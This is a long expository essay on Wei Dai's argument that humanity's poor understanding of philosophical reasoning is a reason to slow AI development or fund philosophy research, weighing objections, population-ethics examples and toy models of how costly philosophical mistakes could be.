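# Unsolved metaphilosophy as a reason to slow AI development or to fund philosophy research first

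## What metaphilosophy is and what solving it would mean

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how philosophical reasoning works, and when its conclusions deserve trust. Academic philosophers who work on it ask what their discipline is for, whether intuitions count as evidence, whether philosophy's methods differ in kind from those of the sciences, and whether philosophy makes progress. A few people who worry about artificial intelligence argue that the subject is urgent. They expect advanced AI to force philosophical decisions on whoever builds or uses it, and they think nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to make those decisions reliably. They see this as a reason to slow AI development, to fund research on philosophical reasoning first, or both.

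Wei Dai has argued this case the longest. On its podcast, in *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), Forethought introduced him as a computer engineer who is known in cryptography and cryptocurrency and has long written about AI safety and decision theory. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he described how he came to metaphilosophy. At ten he liked science, and at fifteen he discovered the philosophy of science, which asks why the scientific method works. At about twenty he thought he had found an elegant answer in probability theory. A reasoner starts with degrees of belief set by a "universal prior" and updates them on evidence by Bayes' rule. The universal prior gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and less weight the longer the program. But some puzzles remained, such as what to believe if someone is about to copy you, or if you will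 forget what you now know.

So at twenty-five he moved to decision theory, the study of rational choice, because he read John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern as showing that probability theory rests on it, and because an AI might need the right decision theory. That turned out to be hard too, and by thirty-five he was asking where decision theory comes from. Philosophers produce it by doing philosophy, but he could not say what doing philosophy consists of. He estimates that at each step, 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far went no further.

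### What the word covers

Dai's early post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) divides metaphilosophy into three questions: what philosophy is, how people practise it, and how to program an AI to do it. Academic philosophers have written a lot about the first two. The third is an engineering question, and it requires more precise answers to the first two, since a programmer needs a much more exact account of a method than a practitioner does.

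Solving metaphilosophy would mean understanding the method that produces answers to philosophical questions, whereas solving philosophy would mean having the answers themselves, such as which decision theory is right, which beings are conscious, and what makes a life good. Similarly, a child who learns long multiplication no longer needs a table of every product. Dai guessed in 2010 that metaphilosophy was slightly easier to solve than philosophy, or at least that people had spent less effort on it. A commenter on Dai's later work remarked that solving metaphilosophy does not have to lead to solving philosophy. People might understand the method perfectly and learn that it cannot answer some questions.

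Metaethics asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true independently of what people think. It is narrower than metaphilosophy, which covers reasoning in every branch of philosophy. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* contrasts ethics with a question about probability. Dai thinks the universal prior is probably wrong or incomplete, and if it is wrong, that seems to be an objective fact unrelated to the peculiarities of human minds. In ethics, he wrote, objective truth either does not exist or is much harder to find. Someone who concludes that there are no objective moral truths has therefore taken a position in metaethics, but still needs to know how to reason well about probability, choice and consciousness.

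Philosophical competence is the ability to reach correct or well-supported answers to philosophical questions, as distinct from the ability to write persuasively about them. A reasoner can have some of it without having a theory of it, just as people can walk without knowing the mechanics of walking. Dai thinks humans have some, and his evidence is the history of probability, in which people went from having no concept of it, to studying gambles, to Bayesian updating, and then to discovering what is wrong with Bayesian updating. This example favours his case, because probability is the part of philosophy that turned most readily into mathematics, and ethics has no comparable record. He also thinks that a mind can be highly intelligent and have no philosophical competence. For example, an agent that maximises expected utility using the universal prior might plan brilliantly. But that prior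 leaves out any universe that no computer program could generate, and the agent would never notice the omission, because nothing in its design lets it question the prior.

### What sort of activity philosophy is

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) is Dai's fullest attempt to say what philosophers are doing. He gave several overlapping descriptions and did not claim that any was complete.

He started from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions that they have no established method for answering. An astronomer knows which measurements would give the mass of a planet, but someone asking whether the suffering of insects matters does not know what measurement or proof would bear on it. If this is right, a question stops counting as philosophy once somebody finds a method for it, which makes the discipline look less productive than it has been. Physics, economics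 and psychology all started inside philosophy. It is less clear how often new fields still split off. When readers of the 2010 post argued about this, one thought there was a decent case that no field had done so in the past 150 years, while others named psychology, mathematical logic and decision theory.

Dai also described philosophy as a way to handle unfamiliar situations. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distributional shift" for cases where a system meets inputs unlike its training data, and Dai thought the systems of 2019 responded to such inputs more or less at random. Humans sometimes notice that a case is strange and feel confused, which at least stops them from applying an old rule with full confidence. His examples include the old puzzle of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for decades or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck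 of dust in the eye, and the question of whether moral concern should extend to learning algorithms. A commenter thought ordinary Bayesian reasoning could account for the confusion. If a coin lands heads a thousand times and then tails once, a reasoner who was nearly sure that it always lands heads becomes less sure of everything about the coin and starts to explore. That seems right for cases like the coin, where the reasoner already has "a coin that sometimes lands tails" on its list of hypotheses, but with the learning algorithms much of the work is finding out what the hypotheses are.

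On a third description, philosophy is a general-purpose but very slow way of solving problems. The slowness is hard to dispute, since some questions have stayed open for thousands of years. Dai offers little support for the claim that philosophy is general-purpose, writing only that we do not seem to have reason to doubt it. One reader did doubt it, replying that philosophers are good at posing questions and breaking them into pieces that a science can work on, but bad at answering them. If Dai is right, it makes sense to use this slow method to find faster ones. In his view, philosophers have done this before. They worked out how science should proceed instead of settling scientific questions one by one, and they did something similar for mathematics with logic. Metaphilosophy would do the same for philosophy.

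The description that matters most for the rest of the argument is philosophy as a debate with no fixed end, which Dai set against mathematics. A mathematical dispute ends when someone produces a proof. Finding the proof may take centuries, but checking it is routine. Dai compared this with the complexity class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly once someone supplies them. In symbols, a claim $x$ has a proof of reasonable length if

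$$\exists p : V(x, p) = 1,$$

where $p$ is the proof and $V$ is a quick checking procedure. One move settles the matter, with perhaps a couple more rounds in practice while people find flaws in the proof and fix them. A longer debate has the form

$$\exists a_1 \, \forall a_2 \, \exists a_3 \ldots : V(x, a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots) = 1,$$

that is, there is an argument such that for every objection there is a reply, and so on, until a judge can rule on the whole exchange. Complexity theorists rank problems by how many such alternations they need. Dai's suggestion is that for philosophy potentially no fixed number is enough.

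A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* pointed out a further difference between mathematics and philosophy. In mathematics every step comes down to axioms and rules that both sides accept, so $V$ exists. Philosophers have no agreed $V$ either, because an argument that nobody has thought of yet may refute any step, and that argument may be refuted in turn. Another reader objected that the axioms of mathematics also rest on intuitive appeal. That is true, but two mathematicians who disagree about an axiom can still agree about what follows from it, and philosophers can rarely isolate their disagreements this way.

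### The machine that may revise its output

To make this more precise, Dai borrowed an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writes an answer and then halts, which shows that the answer is final. Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine can edit what it has already written, and it never has to halt. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and its final output is correct.

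Suppose such a machine is working on a yes-or-no question, and someone who checks its output five times reads no, yes, no, yes, yes. These readings are equally consistent with a machine that has settled on yes and one that will switch to no at the sixth check or much later. The machine already withdrew the yes it gave at the second check, and the repeated yes at the end doesn't rule out another change.

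An observer cannot learn whether the machine's answer is final by waiting longer. Let $a_t$ be the machine's output at look $t$. The answer is final from look $N$ onwards if $a_t = a_N$ for every $t \geq N$. This condition covers infinitely many future readings, but the observer only ever has finitely many past ones. A long run of "yes" would be informative to someone who already knew roughly how long the machine takes, but the machine's definition puts no limit on $N$.

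In a standard example from computability theory, a machine that may revise its output solves a problem that no ordinary program can, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. The machine writes "no", runs the given program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. It always ends up with the right answer, but a person who sees "no" on the tape can't tell whether it is final.

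To Dai, philosophy looks like a process in which people keep changing their minds as new arguments come in and never really know when they have reached the right answer. A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gave the example that philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief for some 2,300 years, until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in the twentieth century. How widely philosophers agreed before Gettier is open to dispute, but anyone who thought the question was settled had no warning that it would reopen. The same reader pointed out that physics gets revised too, and that Newton's laws were stable for less than two centuries. So philosophy differs from science in degree, in that philosophers have few equivalents to the experiments that often expose a wrong theory in physics.

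The comparison is too favorable to philosophy in one respect. A machine that solves a problem in Schmidhuber's sense converges on the right answer by definition, but nobody has shown that human philosophy converges, and some people doubt that there is a correct way of doing philosophy for it to converge on.

Dai then asked what you would do if such a machine were your only means of answering some very important questions. You would try to work out how it operates and build copies. If you could not, you would protect it with many layers of safeguards. For philosophy, this means keeping human civilisation in a state where it can go on thinking. One way to do that is global coordination to stop technological progress, which makes the argument a reason to slow AI down. Another option is to train an AI to imitate the machine's visible behaviour, but without knowing how the original works, there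 is no good way to tell whether the imitation would converge on the same answers. Dai explained this difficulty using a three-part model of philosophical reasoning.

In the discussion below the post, Dai set the standard for solving metaphilosophy as an understanding of what people are really doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy. This understanding should be as good as our current understanding of what doing mathematics or science consists of, and ideally better. For mathematics, that understanding is very good. Logicians can write down axioms and rules of inference, and a computer can mechanically check a proof against them. The standard does not require an answer to every philosophical question, just as the invention of formal logic left many theorems unproved.

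The person Dai was talking to doubted that anyone could tell when they had met it, and proposed the more modest approach of building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, comparing them with each other and with careful human reasoning, and gaining confidence if they kept agreeing. Dai thought this much riskier than real understanding, because all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought to test. Another participant expected philosophers to solve many particular problems first, then notice a few general procedures that generate the solutions, and then find reasons to trust those procedures on new problems. Dai replied that understanding a class of problems can be easier than understanding any one of its members. For example, an AI with a good decision theory could work through a complicated decision that its designers hardly understood.

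### Three designs for an AI that faces philosophical questions

Years earlier, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai had asked what the builder of an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future could do about all these open questions. At the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, hoped to build such a system, which it called a "Friendly AI". The system would need to know what is valuable, which depends on moral philosophy, and moral philosophy depends in turn on the philosophy of mind and metaphysics. It would also need a sound decision theory and epistemology, or it might keep making the same mistakes for ever. Dai saw three ways to proceed, and allowed that a real design might mix them.

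An AI's builders could solve the philosophical problems in advance and code in the solutions, an approach Dai called Normative AI. One drawback is that human philosophers make slow progress. Another is that the builders would have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet. They can foresee some, such as those that arise for a mind that can copy itself, but they don't know which ones they are missing.

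The AI could also consult one or more human philosophers, or a model of them, as a black box, without anyone understanding how they reach their conclusions. Dai objected to this Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI on the grounds that people cannot easily test or debug what they do not understand. Some versions, including one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also seemed to him to need superhuman power before they could begin on philosophy, so no one could test them safely and nothing would guarantee good behaviour in the meantime. A commenter proposed avoiding this with whole brain emulation, which copies human brains into software. Humans would develop and test the emulations themselves, and the AI would only have to protect a team of emulated researchers and act on their conclusions. Dai did not expect accurate emulations in time, and he found it fairly convincing that cruder AI based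 on the brain would come first.

The remaining design, White-Box Metaphilosophical AI, is the one that requires solving metaphilosophy, because its developers would have to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai called it perhaps the most promising design but was still not hopeful, because he saw neither progress nor clear hints about how to proceed. It may also overlap with the other two designs more than it seems to. Many philosophers reject the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and very happy one, because it strikes them as wrong, not because it breaks a rule of inference. If reactions like that are part of the method, then an algorithm for philosophy has to contain many human values, which its developers would have to supply by hand or copy from people.

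The vocabulary has changed since 2013, and researchers now mostly speak of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system aligned in this sense need not have good answers to philosophical questions, and it may act on somebody's bad ones. According to *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026), "corrigibility" originally meant an AI's willingness to let its creator modify its preferences. A corrigible assistant accepts correction and does not act on philosophical views of its own, so it leaves the philosophy to the people it works for.

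A philosophical mistake matters more if nobody can undo it. Lock-in happens when a decision or a set of values becomes practically impossible to reverse. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future could make permanent some errors that nobody can yet see. The long reflection is a proposed period for avoiding this, in which humanity settles moral and philosophical questions before it takes irreversible steps. Toby Ord put the idea forward in his book *The Precipice*. In the discussion under Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he explained that he had pictured it coming before superintelligence and ideally lasting thousands of years.

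Dai wrote that post because he thinks "reflection" is the wrong word. It suggests that people only lack time to think, but in his view they have flaws that more thinking would not necessarily fix. Ord was sympathetic and said he regards reflection and correcting these flaws as parts of the same thing. One of the flaws Dai lists is that humans do not understand the nature of philosophy, so they do not know, even in principle, how to fix many of the others.

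## The argument from philosophical difficulty and what depends on it

Dai had been making his case for years before he posted a short version in 2019 as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He argues that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. He then asks how the arrival of advanced AI could end well, assuming that everything else about the AI goes well. That assumption covers most of what AI safety researchers usually aim for, but leaves the danger that the developers or the AI will be wrong about philosophy.

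### Five routes to a good outcome

At first Dai could think of only three ways for this to go right, which match the three designs he had described in 2013. Other people later suggested numbers 4 and 5 below, which made him slightly more optimistic.

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program the method into the AI, which then solves the problems itself.
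3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulations of humans, and solves the problems that way.
4. Everyone coordinates to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonisation. Humans, perhaps with help from AI, then spend thousands or millions of years on the problems.
5. Developers make AI systems corrigible to their users, and some users care about getting philosophy right. Their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe's resources until somebody solves the problems.

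Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong with each of these routes. The first three have the drawbacks he described in 2013, such as the slow progress of human philosophers and the difficulty of testing a method that nobody understands. A stop to technological progress would have to last a long time, since Dai thinks it fairly likely that humanity needs at least a hundred years. The route through corrigible AI requires that enough users care, that their AIs protect them, and that nobody's ignorance of philosophy causes a disaster in the meantime.

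He mostly blames obstacles that several routes share. Developers compete, so anyone who stops to think loses ground, and coordinating a joint pause is hard. People also have what he calls "human safety problems", meaning that their values and judgment may fail when conditions change quickly or when someone tries to manipulate them. One such failure is value corruption, in which someone's values change because of manipulation, pressure or unfamiliar conditions rather than good reasons. A civilisation that reflects for a million years with corrupted values may never correct them.

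The chance that at least one of the five routes works depends heavily on how much their obstacles overlap. If each had a 15 percent chance of working and they were independent, that chance would be $1 - 0.85^5$, or about 56 percent. If a single obstacle made them all succeed or fail together, it would be only 15 percent. Dai gives no probabilities and does not say how correlated the failures are. Competition clearly threatens a worldwide stop but seems less of a threat to learning from humans, since commercial developers already train their systems on human writing for their own reasons.

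### Whether the list is complete

One commenter objected that, outside mathematics, claims that something can happen in only so many ways look like arguments from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the ways he and others had thought of, and that he had asked readers elsewhere for more. He then suggested that a failed search is useful evidence, because if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach they find looks difficult, the problem probably is difficult.

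The commenter agreed and gave an example from physics. In the 1950s and 60s, after succeeding with electromagnetism and the weak interaction, physicists tried to find a quantum theory of gravity, and hardly anyone expected so little progress half a century later. But the commenter also gave a counterexample. Theories of the kind that describe electromagnetism contain an apparently unavoidable mathematical flaw, the Landau pole, which for years led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach. Other physicists developed renormalisation, a way of calculating despite the flaw, and produced the most precise theory in physics, although it is still mathematically inconsistent. The commenter suspected that AI alignment could likewise make adequate progress without resolving the philosophical difficulties.

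I doubt that this example carries over to the questions that worry Dai. Physicists could rely on an inconsistent theory because experiments agreed with its predictions to many decimal places. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a theory of population ethics is correct, so problems in its foundations matter more.

The failed search is also only weak evidence, since few people took part and the list had already grown from three routes to five. Readers of the post proposed still more. One hoped that AI would make hard philosophical problems easier, as Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments did for the study of cooperation. Another replied that such examples only make what was already there apparent to more people. Someone else suggested turning philosophical questions into scientific ones, as physicists did with the nature of matter. That seems promising for parts of the problem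 of consciousness but less so for ethics, because a complete account of how humans evolved their moral feelings would not settle whether to act on them. A further proposal was never to settle philosophical questions irreversibly, but this would leave enormous opportunities unused.

### The argument as five premises

Dai concluded that philosophical difficulty makes the target we have to hit with AI even smaller than it would otherwise appear. The post does not say what anyone should do about it. To get from there to a policy, someone would have to defend all of the following:

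1. Much of the value of the long-term future depends on right answers to philosophical questions.
2. Humans are not yet reliable enough at philosophy to reach those answers.
3. AI systems are not reliable enough either, and will not become so by default.
4. Advanced AI will soon force people to act on some answers, or will lock answers in.
5. Slowing AI down, or researching philosophical reasoning first, would improve the odds by enough to justify the cost.

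Premise 4 makes this an argument about AI. A commenter suggested to Dai that the problem arises mainly because humans handle unfamiliar moral questions badly, and that AI accelerates it. Dai agreed that without AI, moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up with technology, but said he would still be quite concerned, because a civilisation that reached space more slowly would bring the same flaws with it.

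Premise 5 claims that a slowdown would help and that funding philosophy research would help, and either claim could be true without the other. A slowdown helps if it is achievable and people become wiser in the extra time, or at least avoid irreversible mistakes. This could happen even if philosophers made no progress on metaphilosophy, since a society might use twenty more years to improve its institutions and get used to new kinds of minds. Funding helps if researchers can make progress and the people who build AI use what they find. It could be worthwhile even if a slowdown is politically hopeless, since a few researchers cost almost nothing compared with stopping an industry.

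Someone can also accept the first four premises and reject both remedies, because a serious problem is a reason to act only if some action would make it less serious. While drafting a newsletter summary of the post, the commenter who disagreed with Dai at greatest length thought that many of Dai's points might show that we are doomed, but did not seem to show that anyone should put more effort into these problems now.

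How strong a conclusion the premises support depends on the cost of acting. Let $s$ be the share of the future's value that depends on philosophical answers, $\Delta q$ the amount by which a slowdown raises the probability of getting them right, and $c$ the slowdown's cost as a fraction of the same value. Treating the answers as a single package, the slowdown is worth it on these grounds alone if

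$$s \cdot \Delta q > c.$$

The weakest conclusion is that philosophical difficulty is one more reason for caution. This requires only that $s \cdot \Delta q$ is greater than zero, and the rest of the case for slowing down can come from other reasons, such as the risk of losing control of AI systems. A stronger conclusion is that philosophical difficulty would justify a slowdown even if there were no other dangers. The inequality then has to hold without counting those other dangers, so the sizes of all three numbers matter. The strongest conclusion is that nobody should build advanced AI until somebody has solved metaphilosophy. This requires that each further year of waiting does more good than harm, however many years are needed, and that no easier, partial solution is good enough.

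Dai mostly defends a position between the first and second of these. He has called philosophical difficulty an additional reason to pause or stop AI, but he has also written that it would be enormously risky to go through the AI transition without either solving metaphilosophy or building AI that reaches correct philosophical conclusions by itself. Because he allows for the second alternative, he does not demand a halt until metaphilosophy is solved.

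### What follows if the problems are hard

Two people can agree that these questions are very hard and draw opposite conclusions. A philosopher who had switched to full-time work on AI safety told Dai why they had decided not to work on his list of open problems. For each question, they explained, a researcher would have to study at least ten papers and probably write a book, and would then probably not be confident of any answer and would not persuade other philosophers anyway. The philosopher concluded that other work was a better use of their time. Another participant concluded from the same facts that AI development has to slow down, because otherwise nobody will solve the problems in time.

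The philosopher answered that difficulty would be a reason to slow down if solving the problems before advanced AI arrives would make the future much better. They were more optimistic than Dai about waiting for capable AI assistants and solving the problems with their help. So the two disagree more about whether philosophy will stay this hard than about how hard it is now.

The degree of difficulty also matters. Suppose advanced AI is five years away and the philosophical work would take eight. A three-year delay would then give researchers enough time to finish. If the work would take five hundred years, the same delay would move them from 1 percent of the way to 1.6 percent, which is only worth much if partial progress is useful. If the problems have no solution, more time will not produce one. Difficulty therefore best supports a short delay when the problems are too hard to solve before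 advanced AI arrives but could be solved with a little more time.

Anyone who accepts Dai's estimate of at least a hundred years can't defend a brief pause as time to finish the philosophy. They could still defend it as time to begin, or as a way to make sure that whoever continues the work does so under better conditions. Dai's estimate is for solving the philosophical problems, and finding a method for solving them might take less time.

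Difficulty mostly weakens the case for funding philosophy research, because each additional researcher adds less progress on a harder problem. But a subject that very few people have worked on may still contain some easy results, so the difficulty of the whole problem is a poor guide to what the first few researchers would achieve.

### How much a philosophical mistake could cost

The rest of the argument is weak if the first premise is false. Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, is a good test of that premise because the size of a mistake is easy to calculate. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its wellbeing minus some positive level, so a life below that level subtracts value.

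Suppose a civilisation can support either a billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, which sums everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better, at $10^{12}$ against $10^{11}$. On a critical-level view that subtracts 2 from each person's wellbeing before summing, the smaller population is worth $9.8 \times 10^{10}$ and the larger one $-10^{12}$, which is worse than if nobody existed. The inhabitants of either world might be glad to be alive, so they could not tell from their experience if they had chosen wrongly.

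*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists many more such errors, several of which could occur in a society that is rich, free and satisfied with itself. One concerns digital minds, which may come to greatly outnumber biological ones. Neither owning them nor giving them full voting rights is a safe default. If people own digital minds and treat them like any other software, the minds may live much worse lives than they could have had, and owning them may be wrong even if they are happy. But if digital minds get full voting rights and multiply faster than humans, they will soon be the majority and control most of society. Someone who thinks human values are distinctively important could regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

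Infinite value is also on the list. If an action has any probability $p > 0$ of producing infinite value, its expected value is infinite, because $p \times \infty = \infty$. Ordinary expected-value reasoning ranks such an action above every finite good, but cannot rank it against other such actions. A civilisation that followed this reasoning might use all its resources pursuing something impossible, though it might also miss a real opportunity if it refused to consider infinite value.

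Dai's own, more exotic example comes from *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). "Astronomical waste" is the value lost if humanity never uses the universe's enormous resources, and Dai argued that philosophical errors could lose even more. If every mathematically possible universe exists, there are probably many simulations of our universe running inside much larger ones. Our descendants might be able to influence those larger universes, for example by exploiting a flaw in the computer running the simulation or persuading whoever runs it to let them out. But they might fail to notice the opportunity, miscalculate its worth, or not know how to value the unfamiliar things they find, and no experiment would correct these errors.

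This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify paying. Dai was not sure whether his argument is a form of it, but he pointed out that he was not asking anyone to do the equivalent of paying the mugger. He wanted humanity to reach a position where it could work out the right thing to do. I think this reply succeeds for cheap measures like research. It is weaker as a defence of stopping AI, because people would then accept a large, certain loss for a speculative benefit, which is close to handing over the wallet.

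In the discussion of the 2019 post, Dai accepted that influencing larger universes might turn out to be impossible or not worthwhile, in which case we lose nothing by never solving that problem. One reader accepted the simulation argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, since we risk losing a lot of value, but not as proof that we can't have a pretty good future without it.

Much of this can matter to someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that such a person can replace "the correct moral view" with "the preferences I would have after some ideal process of reflection". They can still be horrified, by their own standards, at what they or their descendants do without that reflection.

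MacAskill uses a calculation to compare these losses with the risk of extinction. He assumes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, its future will be 10 percent as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would then add $0.2 \times 0.1$, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Raising the quality of the surviving future to 100 percent would add $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. He describes these figures as close to his own views. But he also calls tractability the strongest argument against his perspective, since people may not be able to do much about a problem even if it is large.

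These figures include value lost for reasons other than philosophical error. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that future decision-makers might have the right moral beliefs but not care, or might lose to a majority that disagrees. Better philosophy alone would not recover value lost in those ways, so only part of the 72 percent supports Dai's premise. Nobody has estimated how large that part is.

### Ten questions

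Suppose a good future depends on ten philosophical questions, and that civilisation answers each correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. If a single mistake destroys everything, about 11 percent of the possible value survives on average.

Now suppose that each mistake costs a tenth of whatever value is left. Each question then preserves an average of $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$ of the value, and ten of them preserve $0.98^{10}$, about 82 percent. In general, with $n$ questions, a probability $p$ of answering each correctly, and a fraction $d$ of the value lost per mistake, the expected share that survives is

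$$(1 - (1-p)\,d)^n.$$

| Value lost per mistake | Expected value at $p = 0.8$ | Expected value at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 11% | 35% |
| Half | 35% | 60% |
| A tenth | 82% | 90% |

Civilisation is equally good at philosophy throughout the middle column, yet the result ranges from near-disaster to a very good future, depending mostly on how much damage a single mistake is assumed to do. When mistakes are fatal, it also matters whether the answers are independent. If all ten came from the same method and were right or wrong together, the 11 percent would become 80 percent. When each mistake does little damage, the same change only raises the expected value from 82 to 87 percent.

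Philosophical mistakes remain a substantial problem even under the forgiving assumption. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and the future would then be 82 percent as good as the best feasible one, eliminating the risk of extinction adds about 16 percent of the best feasible value, and eliminating the philosophical mistakes adds about 14 percent. I made up the probability of 0.8 per question, so these figures are not estimates for the real world. They show that philosophical errors can be a problem on the same scale as extinction even if no single error is catastrophic.

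Moorhouse and MacAskill have a toy model much closer to the harsh end. They treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth $2^{-5}$, or about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. A future can do well on almost every factor and still have little value. For example, factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

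The model is pessimistic partly because it assumes that a terrible score on each factor is as likely as an excellent one. If each factor instead fell between 0.8 and 1, the average future with five factors would be worth 0.59. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to leave out futures with negative value, which a product of positive numbers can never produce. It also observes that with hundreds of factors the average future could be worth $10^{-20}$ of a near-best one, and concludes that improving the future probably matters more than survival even if the work is extremely intractable. To me this looks more like a reason to distrust the model. With uniform factors, 67 are enough to reach a number that small, and the number of factors depends largely on how finely someone divides up the issues.

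### Pretty good and optimal futures

A common reply to Dai is that we don't need the best possible future. A commenter on the 2019 post suggested that it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future, and very hard or impossible to solve them well enough for an optimal one. Dai accepted that there is a significant chance we will be lucky in this way, but thought it unwise to rely on that while trying to minimise the risk of catastrophe.

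Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a world they call "common-sense utopia". About a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people would probably settle for this. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether it is at least half as good as the best feasible future. They count a future as half as good if having it guaranteed is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

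On this definition, someone who thinks common-sense utopia achieves only a small fraction of what is possible should give it up for a gamble with a large chance that everyone dies. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems bizarre. They still conclude that most plausible moral views imply it, because those views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

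Their clearest case is a view on which value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. They argue that putting a ceiling on value usually doesn't avoid this problem. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any aliens in it, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the ceiling applies to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a civilisation spread across every reachable star fails to be mostly great once it contains a single star system's worth of bad things.

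The authors identify only one family of easygoing views. These views put a low ceiling on the value humanity can add, and they subtract bad things from good things before applying the ceiling. This implies that a future with a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of bad things and one common-sense utopia would count as mostly great, which the authors find strange.

Someone who rejects the gamble with extinction could argue instead that the bizarre conclusion discredits the fussy views. That seems reasonable to me, since we may have better grounds for believing that a world of free and happy people is very good than for believing any theory of how to add up value across galaxies. The paper also considers only views that can rank every pair of gambles, which many people's moral views can't do. Someone uncertain between the two kinds of view must also decide how to average them.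 If they give a third of their confidence to a view without a ceiling and two-thirds to views on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, a simple average makes that utopia worth about 0.53, just over the line. The paper favors other ways of averaging that give the view without a ceiling more weight, though it calls such comparisons very thorny.

The strength of Dai's premise depends on the reader's ethics. The claim that unsolved philosophy puts almost all value at risk requires a fussy view, and Dai wrote *Beyond Astronomical Waste* on behalf of what he called the total utilitarian in him. An easygoing reader can accept only the weaker claim that a few particular mistakes would be very bad. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse himself warned against thinking of a future as barren because it is worth only a tiny fraction of the best one. The joy and freedom in it would be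 real, and could far exceed all the good humanity has achieved so far.

A narrow target is also not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of powered flight: very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. The comparison only partly supports Dai's critics, because engineers can see whether a machine flies, and a civilisation has no comparable way to see that its population ethics is wrong.

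Another reply is that ordinary decent values are enough, because people who are kind, free and rich will correct their mistakes as they notice them, as they have done before. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less confident, because most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments. These practices came from prevailing moral beliefs, not a lack of resources, and often it was not obvious even to the victims that they were wrong. Today, societies full of decent people raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions on farms.

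The same history also supports the critics, since people turned against slavery without solving metaphilosophy. The commenter who was drafting the newsletter similarly told Dai that, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has created situations that people's values can't handle. The commenter also called this a weak argument, because if our ancestors' values had become corrupted, we would have inherited those values and would approve of the result. Moral corrections also took centuries, so this history is reassuring only if people will still have the chance to make them.

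Forethought asked Dai in its interview whether a good future needs philosophical convergence or whether well-designed institutions are enough. Institutions that let people with different values live side by side would reduce the damage from many errors, because no single answer would govern everyone. They would work less well for digital minds, since somebody has to decide who counts as a member. Two equally kind people could disagree about whether a certain program can suffer, so that one switches it off without hesitation while the other thinks this is killing. Being kind doesn't help them work out who is right, and an institution that leaves the choice to the program's owner has already assumed that the program is not a member.

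## Whether humans can be trusted to reason about philosophy

The two people who disagree about the program would have to reason their way to an answer, and Dai's argument assumes that humans cannot yet do this reliably. Professional philosophers ought to be the best counterexample, since they train for years to think carefully about such questions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether that training protects moral judgments from morally irrelevant influences.

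### The same dilemmas in a different order

They relied mainly on the trolley problem. In the version they call Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a heavy person into the boxcar's path. Many people accept flipping the switch, but most reject pushing. The usual justification is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect.

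Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed trolley cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who saw Push first tended to condemn both Push and Switch, while those who saw Switch first tended to approve of Switch and condemn only Push. The order had about the same effect on all three groups.

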